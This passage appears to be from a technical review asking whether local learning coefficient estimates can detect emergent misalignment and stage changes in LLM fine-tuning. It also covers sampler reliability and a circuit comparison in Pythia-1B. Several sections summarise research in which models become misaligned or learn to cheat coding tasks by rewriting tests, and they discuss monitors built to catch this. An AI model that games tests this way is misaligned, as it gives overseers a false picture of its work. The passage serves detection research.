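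The transition may also depend on the adapter's size. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), which used insecure code, misalignment among coherent prose answers fell from 15.8% to 3.1% as the adapter's rank rose from 1 to 64. But Turner and colleagues found misalignment rates of up to 36% when they trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-14B on harmful advice. A transition seen in a rank-1 adapter may therefore be absent from larger adapters on some datasets.

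### Misalignment that follows the loss

The way researchers count misaligned answers can make a gradual change look abrupt. Rao and colleagues, like Turner and colleagues, count a coherent answer as misaligned if a judge model scores its alignment below 30 out of 100. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, the misalignment rate rises from almost zero to only 2.3% as the average score falls from 90 to 60, then to 16% as the average falls another 15 points. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that measured misalignment changes substantially when researchers rescore the same answers with a different judge or threshold.

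The clearest evidence for gradual change is in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen and Phi-4 models on several narrow datasets and found that misalignment usually rose smoothly as the training loss fell. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with various learning-rate schedules, looking for a solution that fit the data equally well but stayed better aligned, and found none. On 320 questions about harmful behavior, no run with a lower loss scored more than about 2 points better than a run with a higher loss.

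The correlation between loss and alignment was 0.84 on those questions but only 0.51 on 200 everyday questions, where the loss explains about a quarter of the variation. The study mainly compares runs by their final loss, so each run could still contain a short period of rapid change. If misalignment follows the loss, a correct LLC curve should show no separate stage, and finding none would be evidence for the method.

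In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a control copy trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both random seeds. In the affected runs, the model had on average learned 93% of the coding task before its alignment differed significantly from the control's. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1's alignment stayed close to the control's until step 8 of 40 and then deteriorated sharply. In models trained on reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared much earlier, after about 39% of the training progress.

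A gradual decline also becomes statistically significant at some checkpoint, so these dates don't prove that the change was sudden. But they show that success on the training task can be a poor guide to misalignment. The LLC would be useful in these runs if it changed after the model learned the task and before the model's answers to other questions got worse.

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) have already built a strong competing monitor, which tracks how a model's internal activations move along seven directions associated with traits such as honesty and harmlessness. They trained it on four datasets and tested it on three others, using models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of 217 checkpoints with misalignment above 6%, it missed 1.8%. A monitor based on training loss missed 47%, probably because the same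 loss can correspond to different amounts of misalignment on different datasets. Loss and misalignment could still be smoothly related within each dataset.

Even the seven-trait monitor rarely gave advance warning. Of 24 runs that became misaligned, it flagged four before they reached the 6% threshold, 16 at the same checkpoint and four afterwards. An LLC estimate that reliably changed even two checkpoints earlier would be an improvement.

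### Sudden gains in reinforcement learning

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports the sharpest jump. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to solve programming puzzles in a new language that it could not have seen. The original model failed every puzzle in the chosen family, even with 128 attempts at each. The model learned nothing from GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward, because a group of responses with no successes provides no signal. The researchers therefore first rewarded the model for each test its program passed, then switched to the pass-or-fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps before climbing to nearly 100%.

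A jump like this can occur without a new internal structure. Suppose one parameter sets the log-odds of using a successful strategy, and p is the probability of using it. In the simplified version of GRPO with large groups, p grows at a rate proportional to (p(1−p))^(3/2). Going from 0.01% to 1% then takes about 4.6 times as long as going from 1% to 99%. With 16 responses per prompt, as in the experiment, the early climb takes even longer because most groups contain no success. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar amplification in chess, where reinforcement learning brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent on hard puzzles.

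The LLC estimate could mislead researchers in this example because, with the behavioral loss, it depends on p even though the true λ doesn't. At τr² = 100, the parameter's contribution is only 0.005 at p = 0.01%, peaks at p = 50% and then falls. A peak in the LLC curve during the jump could therefore reflect only the changing probability. The estimate would add information only if it changed during the 450-step plateau by more than the success rate can explain. Counting rare successes is also a strong baseline, since each training step already produces 768 responses.

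The mix of problems can determine whether learning looks sudden. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, used GRPO to train Qwen models to multiply numbers of different lengths. When the lengths were close together, the models progressed steadily from easier to harder problems. When the gaps were large, accuracy on the next length stayed flat for a long time before jumping, and the hardest problems remained unsolved after 1,000 steps.

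Their theory explains why. If a problem needs L correct steps, the expected reward is roughly Δ^L, where Δ measures how reliably the model performs each step. For L = 35, the reward is 0.0004 at Δ = 0.8, 0.17 at 0.95 and 0.70 at 0.99. In the small transformer they analyze, Δ rises as attention becomes more focused on the right input. Further sharpening of attention, the same internal change that solved the short problems, thus produces the jump on long ones. An LLC measured on fixed examples should change while attention sharpens, without showing a new stage when the model starts to solve the long problems.

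### Gradual change and hidden changes of strategy

Many reinforcement learning runs show no obvious jump. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual weights and the log-probabilities of fixed text in 13 settings. Straight lines fit both well, with typical R² values above 0.7. Those values alone don't rule out jumps, because a straight line fitted to an otherwise flat run with one sudden jump halfway through has an R² of 0.75. The stronger evidence is that models extrapolated from earlier checkpoints performed about as well as models trained further. These runs would be useful negative cases for the LLC, although a straight path through weight space can still cross a region where behavior changes quickly.

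Performance curves are often smooth too. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to the pass rate against the logarithm of compute, and *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) predicts later performance from the first 30% of training steps. But *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that an average over five benchmarks is smoother than some of the individual benchmarks' curves, so a jump in one skill can disappear in the average.

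A model can also change strategy without a change in its reward. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models that learn to cheat on coding tasks by rewriting the tests. They first try to cheat and fail, then go back to solving the problems honestly, and later cheat successfully. An honest solution and a successful cheat can earn the same reward, so the LLC might reveal a change that doesn't appear in the reward curve. Inspecting the responses would reveal it too, at least when the cheating is easy to recognize.

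Behavior alone can predict cheating before a run begins. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 coding runs and defined the onset of cheating as the first step where at least half the responses cheat. Their simulator learned from ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and predicted the median onset in a 4-billion-parameter model with an error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of the larger model. The simulator predicts only a range of onset times for each training setup, so the LLC could still help identify which runs will start cheating early.

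### A test that could fail

Emergent misalignment is the best place to start because it is easy to produce and has a good control. Nghiem and colleagues trained the same models on either dangerous or safe answers to identical questions about extreme sports. Training on dangerous answers led to misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, compared with less than 0.5% for safe answers. In Llama, training on safe answers still moved the seven traits 72% as far as training on dangerous answers did.

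The LLC test needs this control because LoRA can raise the LLC estimate regardless of the data. In the earlier 2 × 2 example, the behavioral λ of a rank-1 adapter rises from 1 to 3/2 as soon as B moves away from zero. The estimate rises more gradually as B grows, so it should rise early in safe runs too.

Researchers should choose the evaluation loss before training. A suitable choice is the KL version of the behavioral loss on a fixed set of general questions, each with one helpful and one harmful answer. A benchmark score would not work, because λ is zero if every small perturbation of the weights leaves the score unchanged. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that benchmark scores often stay exactly the same under weight perturbations, whereas likelihood-based measures change smoothly.

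The test could run as follows:

1. Use pilot runs to choose the sampler settings, and publish them with the evaluation text before the main runs.
2. Train 20 pairs of rank-1 adapters on dangerous and safe answers of matched length, and save a checkpoint every five steps.
3. Define onset as the first checkpoint where two judges both find more than 6% of answers misaligned, provided the rate stays above 6% at the next two checkpoints.
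4. At every checkpoint, record the LLC estimate, the gradient norm and the trace of the Fisher information on the evaluation text.
5. Set an alarm threshold for each signal using separate safe runs, so that each gives a false alarm in about one safe run in 20.

The LLC passes if it gives an alarm before onset, and before both baselines, in at least 15 of the 20 dangerous runs, with no more than two false alarms in the safe runs. A tie counts as a loss. If the LLC and the better baseline were equally likely to come first, the LLC would win 15 or more runs only about 2% of the time.

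The Fisher trace is an especially hard baseline to beat, because the LLC estimate is a multiple of it when all the curvatures are far below the sampler's threshold. The pilot runs therefore need to find settings at which the sampler constrains many directions. If no such settings give stable estimates, the LLC has failed in this application.

If the LLC passed the test, it would have one practical advantage over the seven-trait monitor, though passing wouldn't make it the better monitor. Setting the LLC's alarm threshold requires only safe runs, while the trait monitor also needs examples of dangerous training. When its developers removed nearly all of these examples, the trait monitor missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints.

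If the LLC changes while a model's answers still look safe, researchers can scale up the adapter at that checkpoint. If this brings out misalignment, and the same scaling doesn't do so at earlier checkpoints or in the safe run, the LLC has detected a change that isn't visible in the model's ordinary behavior.

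## Whether the estimates can be trusted in large language models

Nobody knows the true local learning coefficient λ of a large language model, so a wrong estimate is hard to recognize. The estimate can differ from λ for two reasons. First, the sampling chain may not sample the distribution that the researcher specified. Second, even a perfect sample gives an average at one inverse temperature and one localization strength, whereas λ is defined in the limit as the loss gap goes to zero. Longer chains and better samplers reduce only the first error.

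### Samplers tested against known answers

Most proofs that SGLD converges assume a limit on how fast the gradient of the loss grows as the weights grow. *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark for samplers, shows that deep linear networks violate this assumption, because with N layers the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N. For example, if the loss is w⁴, the step size is 0.00001 and nβ = 1,000, a gradient step from any point beyond |w| = 10 lands further from zero than it started, and the next step overshoots by more. A chain that starts near zero may never get that far, which could explain why SGLD often works, but Hitchcock and Hoogland consider its success an open theoretical problem.

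Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore generate solutions whose λ they can calculate, and test samplers on those. Lau and colleagues had compared their estimates with the lowest λ of any solution, which is only a lower bound on the λ of the solution they were measuring. Hitchcock and Hoogland's "special" solutions have the lowest possible λ, in networks of about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. Their "generic" solutions are less degenerate, and their λ can feasibly be calculated only in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters.

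The benchmark covers five samplers, including plain SGLD and a version with RMSProp preconditioning, which scales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradient. Every sampler was right on average at some step size, but many plain SGLD chains diverged at those step sizes. The preconditioned version and another adaptive sampler, based on Adam, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and put pairs of solutions in the right order more often.

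Mistakes with the preconditioned sampler are easier to notice than mistakes with plain SGLD. If the step size is too large, the loss trace spikes and the estimates come out orders of magnitude above d/2, the maximum possible value. Hitchcock and Hoogland also tested both samplers on the attention heads of a four-layer transformer, where the true λ is unknown. When the step size was too large, the preconditioned sampler returned no number, while plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong estimate with no warning sign.

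A quadratic loss suggests why plain SGLD can give wrong estimates without diverging. With weak localization, finite steps inflate the contribution of a direction with curvature μ from ½ to ½/(1 − ηnβμ/4), where η is the step size. At ηnβμ = 2 the contribution is twice what it should be, but the chain stays stable until ηnβμ reaches 4. Flatter directions may not have equilibrated and so may contribute too little, which can partly cancel the inflation. Preconditioning makes the effective steps more equal across directions, so the steep directions probably become unstable together.

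The errors also depend on the solution. Plain SGLD underestimated λ at special solutions but was accurate at generic ones, while both adaptive samplers overestimated λ at generic solutions. Either pattern would exaggerate the difference in λ between a more degenerate checkpoint and a less degenerate one. The estimates can still put the checkpoints in the right order, but the size of the change between them isn't reliable.

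### Compression as an outside check

Urdshals and colleagues looked for a way to check the estimates in real language models. If λ measures description length, a model with a higher λ should tolerate less compression. They rounded the weights of Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters to a limited number of evenly spaced values. They recorded how many values each checkpoint needed to keep its loss from rising by more than 0.5.

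Their argument for the link compares two volumes. Rounding d weights to a grid with spacing h confines the model to a cell of volume about h^d. The region where the loss rises by less than ε has volume about ε^λ. For the cell to fit inside the region, each weight needs about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits.

Over a selected range of checkpoints, the number of values needed rose linearly with the estimated LLC (R² of at least 0.98). This is encouraging because the rounding test doesn't use a sampler. However, both quantities rise steadily during training, so they would correlate even if they measured unrelated things, and plotting the number of values against the training step gives similar curves. An unusual jump in one that coincided with a jump in the other would be more convincing evidence.

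The volume argument also explains less than the straight lines suggest. At ε = 0.5 it gives λ/d bits per weight, which is at most half a bit and too little to store two values. It also implies that the logarithm of the number of values, rather than the number itself, is linear in λ.

Curvature alone would produce a similar relationship. If the rounding errors are random, the loss rises by about h²/24 times the sum of the curvatures (the Hessian trace), where h is the spacing between rounded values. The number of values needed for a given rise in loss therefore grows with the square root of that sum. Urdshals and colleagues' result supports the estimate as a measure of how sensitive the model is to small weight changes. It doesn't show that the estimate measures more than curvature, because they didn't compare compressibility with the Hessian trace.

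Other kinds of compression gave mixed results. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with low-rank approximations, models with a higher LLC mostly tolerated less compression, but the relationship flattened late in training for the largest model. Removing attention heads changed the loss too erratically for a comparison.

Urdshals and colleagues used the preconditioned sampler with nβ = 30, γ = 300 and only 100 steps per chain for models with at least a billion parameters. They couldn't get stable estimates at β = 1/log n, the value the theory justifies, and they say their estimates are at best meaningful up to the unknown effect of using a different β. A single estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on an Nvidia H200 GPU, so estimates for 20 fine-tuning checkpoints would take about 70 hours.

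### Where the LLC and the Hessian trace disagree

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* describes a case in which the LLC estimate and the Hessian trace, a standard measure of curvature, moved in opposite directions late in training. The researchers trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 53, a task that produces grokking. Averaged over 100 runs, both measures peaked before the networks generalized and then fell together. After accuracy leveled off, the LLC estimate kept falling to a plateau while the trace began to rise. The researchers think weight decay was still simplifying the network while making the remaining constrained directions steeper.

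The LLC estimate is therefore not just the trace in another form, but curvature could still explain why the two disagree. Suppose ten directions each have a curvature of 10, and the sampler's threshold is 1. The trace, which is the sum of the curvatures, is 100, and the formula for a quadratic loss gives an estimate of 4.5. If five directions become flat and the other five steepen to 30, the trace rises to 150 while the estimate falls to 2.4. To find out whether the estimate contains anything beyond curvature, researchers have to compare it with the individual curvatures, not only their sum.

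The same study tests a formula for λ in the trained network, ½K(3p − 1), where K is the number of hidden units and p is the modulus. The estimates grew linearly with both, as the formula predicts. But an estimator that only counted parameters would also have passed this test, because the network has 3pK parameters and half that number is close to the formula's value. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formula gives 80,896 and half the parameter count is 81,408.

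Another of the study's formulas covers memorizing solutions when the hidden weights are frozen and only the output weights vary. For the same network, it gives at most 27,136. This isn't comparable to the value for generalizing solutions, because that calculation varies all the weights. Comparing them would suggest that memorizing is simpler than generalizing, the opposite of the study's explanation of grokking.

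### Testing the geometry against a known circuit

Ji and colleagues compared the estimated local learning coefficient with the full list of curvatures in Pythia-1B at all 154 published checkpoints. They also had an independent account of what parts of the model do. The model has 144 components, with eight attention heads and one feed-forward layer in each of its 16 layers. Its task was to predict closing brackets in nested strings such as "( [ ] )".

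The researchers removed components and altered their outputs, and used the results to assign 26 of them to a five-stage circuit. These components read the brackets, update a record of which ones are open, retrieve the type that must close next, convert it into a closing bracket and adjust the final prediction. Removing the directions that encode the open brackets reduced accuracy on closing brackets from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing the same number of random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. The researchers found the circuit without using any geometric measurements, so it was a fair reference for checking such measurements.

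### A sampler that leaves the neighborhood

Before comparing the circuit with the geometry, Ji and colleagues checked how far plain SGLD moves the weights. They tested five components and the full model at four checkpoints, running two chains of 160 steps for each of the 24 combinations. With γ = 100, nβ = 636 and a step size of 0.00001, the median chain had moved the weights by about three times their typical size by the end. With a step size ten times larger, it had moved them by nearly seven times.

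None of these chains ended in the region where the model's predictions stayed approximately the same, which the researchers defined partly by a KL divergence of at most 0.02 nats. At least 21 of the 24 combinations gave negative estimates, because the gradient term had fine-tuned the model on the sampling data. In the full model at the last checkpoint, sampling with the smaller step size lowered the loss on closing brackets from 1.38 to 0.81.

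Most of the movement comes from the noise. After 160 steps with a noise variance of 0.00001, each weight has moved by about 0.04, while a typical weight in these tests was about 0.01 to 0.02. The localization penalty doesn't prevent this, since γ = 100 allows a flat direction to spread to 0.1. Keeping the displacement near 5% of a typical weight would require a γ of about 700,000. The loss gradient would then be negligible, so the chain would sample only the Gaussian prior around the checkpoint.

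These chains used plain SGLD, so the exact displacements may not apply to the preconditioned sampler. But preconditioning is meant to change how quickly a chain reaches its target distribution without changing the distribution. At the γ of 300 that Urdshals and colleagues used, that distribution can still spread to about 0.06 along flat directions.

### What remains when predictions are preserved

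Ji and colleagues replaced the chains with random perturbations of one component at a time and kept only the ones that preserved the model's predictions. They used the KL version of the behavioral loss. They also approximated the full distribution of curvatures for each component, which let them calculate the quadratic estimate at any temperature without a sampler.

Inside this region, curvature alone predicted the average rise in loss to within 0.04% for perturbations of 2.5% of a typical weight. With nβ/γ at 10,000, measured in units of typical weight size, the next correction after curvature was 0.032% of the estimate.

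The curvatures also have no gap between large and small values. Raising nβ/γ from 100 to one million therefore increased the quadratic estimate for a typical component about 500-fold at the final checkpoint, with no sign of a plateau. Changing the localization strength can produce almost any estimate in that range, so none of these estimates can be read as λ.

This doesn't prove that curvature determines the true λ, because no measurement at a finite temperature can rule out contributions like the one from a w⁴ loss. But nobody has a way to reach the limit that defines λ in a model this large.

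### Whether geometry follows what components do

Ji and colleagues measured each component's causal effect by setting its output to zero and recording how much the model's predictions changed. They then tested whether changes in geometry between neighboring checkpoints correlated with changes in this effect. The table gives median partial rank correlations, which control for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step.

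| Change in geometric measure | Change in the component's own effect | Change in the median effect across components | Own effect, circuit components only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Large-temperature count | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Curvature when scaling the output | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Quartic coefficient | −0.07 | – | 0.02 |

The Fisher trace, which is the sum of a component's curvatures, has a correlation of 0.51 with the component's own effect, but it tracks the median effect across the model almost equally well. It mostly follows a trend that all the components share, so it is a poor way to find out which component is changing.

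The large-temperature count is the quadratic estimate with nβ/γ set to one million, where it comes closest to counting constrained directions. It is more specific to each component, but it barely changes as the circuit's influence grows, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to use the LLC to watch a mechanism form. When a circuit component becomes more important, directions that are already constrained become steeper, which raises the trace but adds almost nothing to the count.

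Ji and colleagues also used a simpler measurement, scaling a component's output slightly up and down and measuring the curvature of the resulting loss. This curvature had the strongest correlation with the component's effect. The high correlation isn't surprising, because scaling the output is close to a small version of removing the component. But once they controlled for the curvature, the Fisher trace had almost no remaining association with the component's effect (0.07).

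The quartic coefficient measures how the loss departs from its quadratic approximation as perturbations grow, so estimating it could provide information that curvature doesn't. However, it also mainly followed a trend shared across the model and didn't identify which components mattered.

Tests on pairs of components gave a little more support to the idea that geometry beyond curvature carries information. They used a measure of how changing one component alters the model's response to changes in a second. On three independent sets of inputs, this measure had a correlation of 0.14 to 0.16 with the pair's interaction when both components were removed, compared with about 0.05 for control pairs. The association is weak, but it remained after the researchers controlled for ordinary curvature.

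Measuring components one at a time can also miss groups whose members compensate for one another when one is removed. At step 32,000, removing all eight first-layer heads together lowered the model's preference for the correct closing bracket by 2.80, while the effects of removing them separately added up to only 0.08. Changes in the sum of the heads' Fisher traces correlated with changes in their separate effects (0.71) but not with changes in their joint effect (0.03). A head-by-head study of fine-tuning could therefore overlook an important change in the heads' joint effect.

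The study covers one model and one artificial task, and the match between LLC estimates and causal effects may be weaker elsewhere. At the final checkpoint, the ranking of the 144 components by LLC, estimated using a sampler with an accept-or-reject step, had a correlation of 0.64 with their ranking by causal effect. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16.

### Can an estimate be useful far from the checkpoint?

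An estimate may carry information even if the sampler has left the checkpoint's neighborhood. Other methods confirmed the discoveries made with these estimates in small transformers, which suggests that the estimates were informative there, whether or not they were close to λ.

Ji and colleagues provide some support for this defense. They ran conventional SGLD on every component at every checkpoint, with settings that moved the weights far outside the region where the model's predictions are preserved. They then compared the estimates with how well a linear readout could recover the distance to the next bracket that must be closed from the model's internal activations. The correlation over training was 0.75, and 0.46 after controlling for loss, weight size and training step. None of the local measurements tracked how the readout's accuracy changed over training.

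Between neighboring checkpoints, however, the correlation was only 0.02. The estimates followed the slow development of the skill but couldn't show when it changed, which is a serious weakness for detecting stages.

For the whole-model estimates, the perturbations damaged the model so badly that its loss on closing brackets was roughly 10 nats at every checkpoint. The estimate is nβ times the difference between that loss and the checkpoint's own loss, so it rose as the checkpoint improved. Assuming a constant perturbed loss explained 92% of the variation in the estimates over training, but only 49% from step 2,000 onwards. An LLC curve that mirrors the loss curve may therefore provide little information beyond the loss itself.

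### Telling two post-training checkpoints apart

Ji and colleagues' results suggest a problem for estimates in fine-tuning, though they didn't study it. Suppose fine-tuning changes each weight by 1% of its typical size, while the sampler moves it by three times its typical size. The samples around the two checkpoints could then have nearly the same average loss. With nβ = 30 and an average sampled loss of 10 for both, a checkpoint with a loss of 2.0 would have an estimate of 240, and one with a loss of 1.5 would have an estimate of 255. The difference of 15 is just nβ times the difference between the checkpoints' losses, which the researcher already knew.

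Using the behavioral loss doesn't solve this. If the perturbed model's predictions are close to uniform, their divergence from the checkpoint's predictions mostly reflects how confident the checkpoint was. For a choice between two tokens, the divergence is 0 when the checkpoint gives each a probability of 50%, and 0.64 nats when it gives one of them 99%. If reinforcement learning made the model more confident, a sampler that moved far from the checkpoint would therefore return a higher estimate, while one that stayed close could return a lower estimate.

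Smaller perturbations avoid this problem, but the estimate then mostly reflects curvature, which researchers can measure directly. The estimate might still capture something beyond curvature in an oversized LoRA adapter, where the theory predicts a large difference. In a full model, a fair test would compare the LLC estimate with the curvature distribution at the same checkpoints.

A study of fine-tuning should at least report how far the sampler moved the weights, how far fine-tuning moved them, and whether the samples preserved the model's predictions. It should also use the same random perturbations at both checkpoints, as Ji and colleagues did, so that much of the sampling noise cancels. In Pythia-1B, the large-temperature count typically varied by 1.4% between random probes, so using different probes at each checkpoint could hide a small effect of fine-tuning.

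### Comparisons that hold up

The estimates are safest to use for ranking checkpoints or components when all are estimated with the same loss, data, perturbed parameters and sampler settings. In a test on 18 components of Pythia-1B, doubling or halving the perturbation size or the temperature barely changed the ranking, with correlations of at least 0.975. In the conventional SGLD runs, leaving out the early part of each chain nearly doubled the typical estimate, but the rankings with and without it had a correlation of 0.994.

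Larger changes in the method can reverse a trend. Ji and colleagues measured perturbations relative to each component's weights, using either the final checkpoint or the current one. Over pretraining, the Fisher trace of one early feed-forward layer fell from 2.80 to 0.51 when measured relative to the final weights, and rose from 0.13 to 0.51 when measured relative to the current weights. The true λ doesn't depend on this choice. This problem should be milder in fine-tuning if the typical size of the weights barely changes.

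Absolute values don't hold up, and neither do comparisons between models that needed different settings.

Estimates from different losses aren't comparable either, even when the losses seem closely related. When Ji and colleagues scored only the model's choice among the four closing brackets instead of its predictions over the whole vocabulary, the typical estimate fell by about a third on artificial strings. With the same model and settings, it fell by a factor of about 1,700 on natural text.
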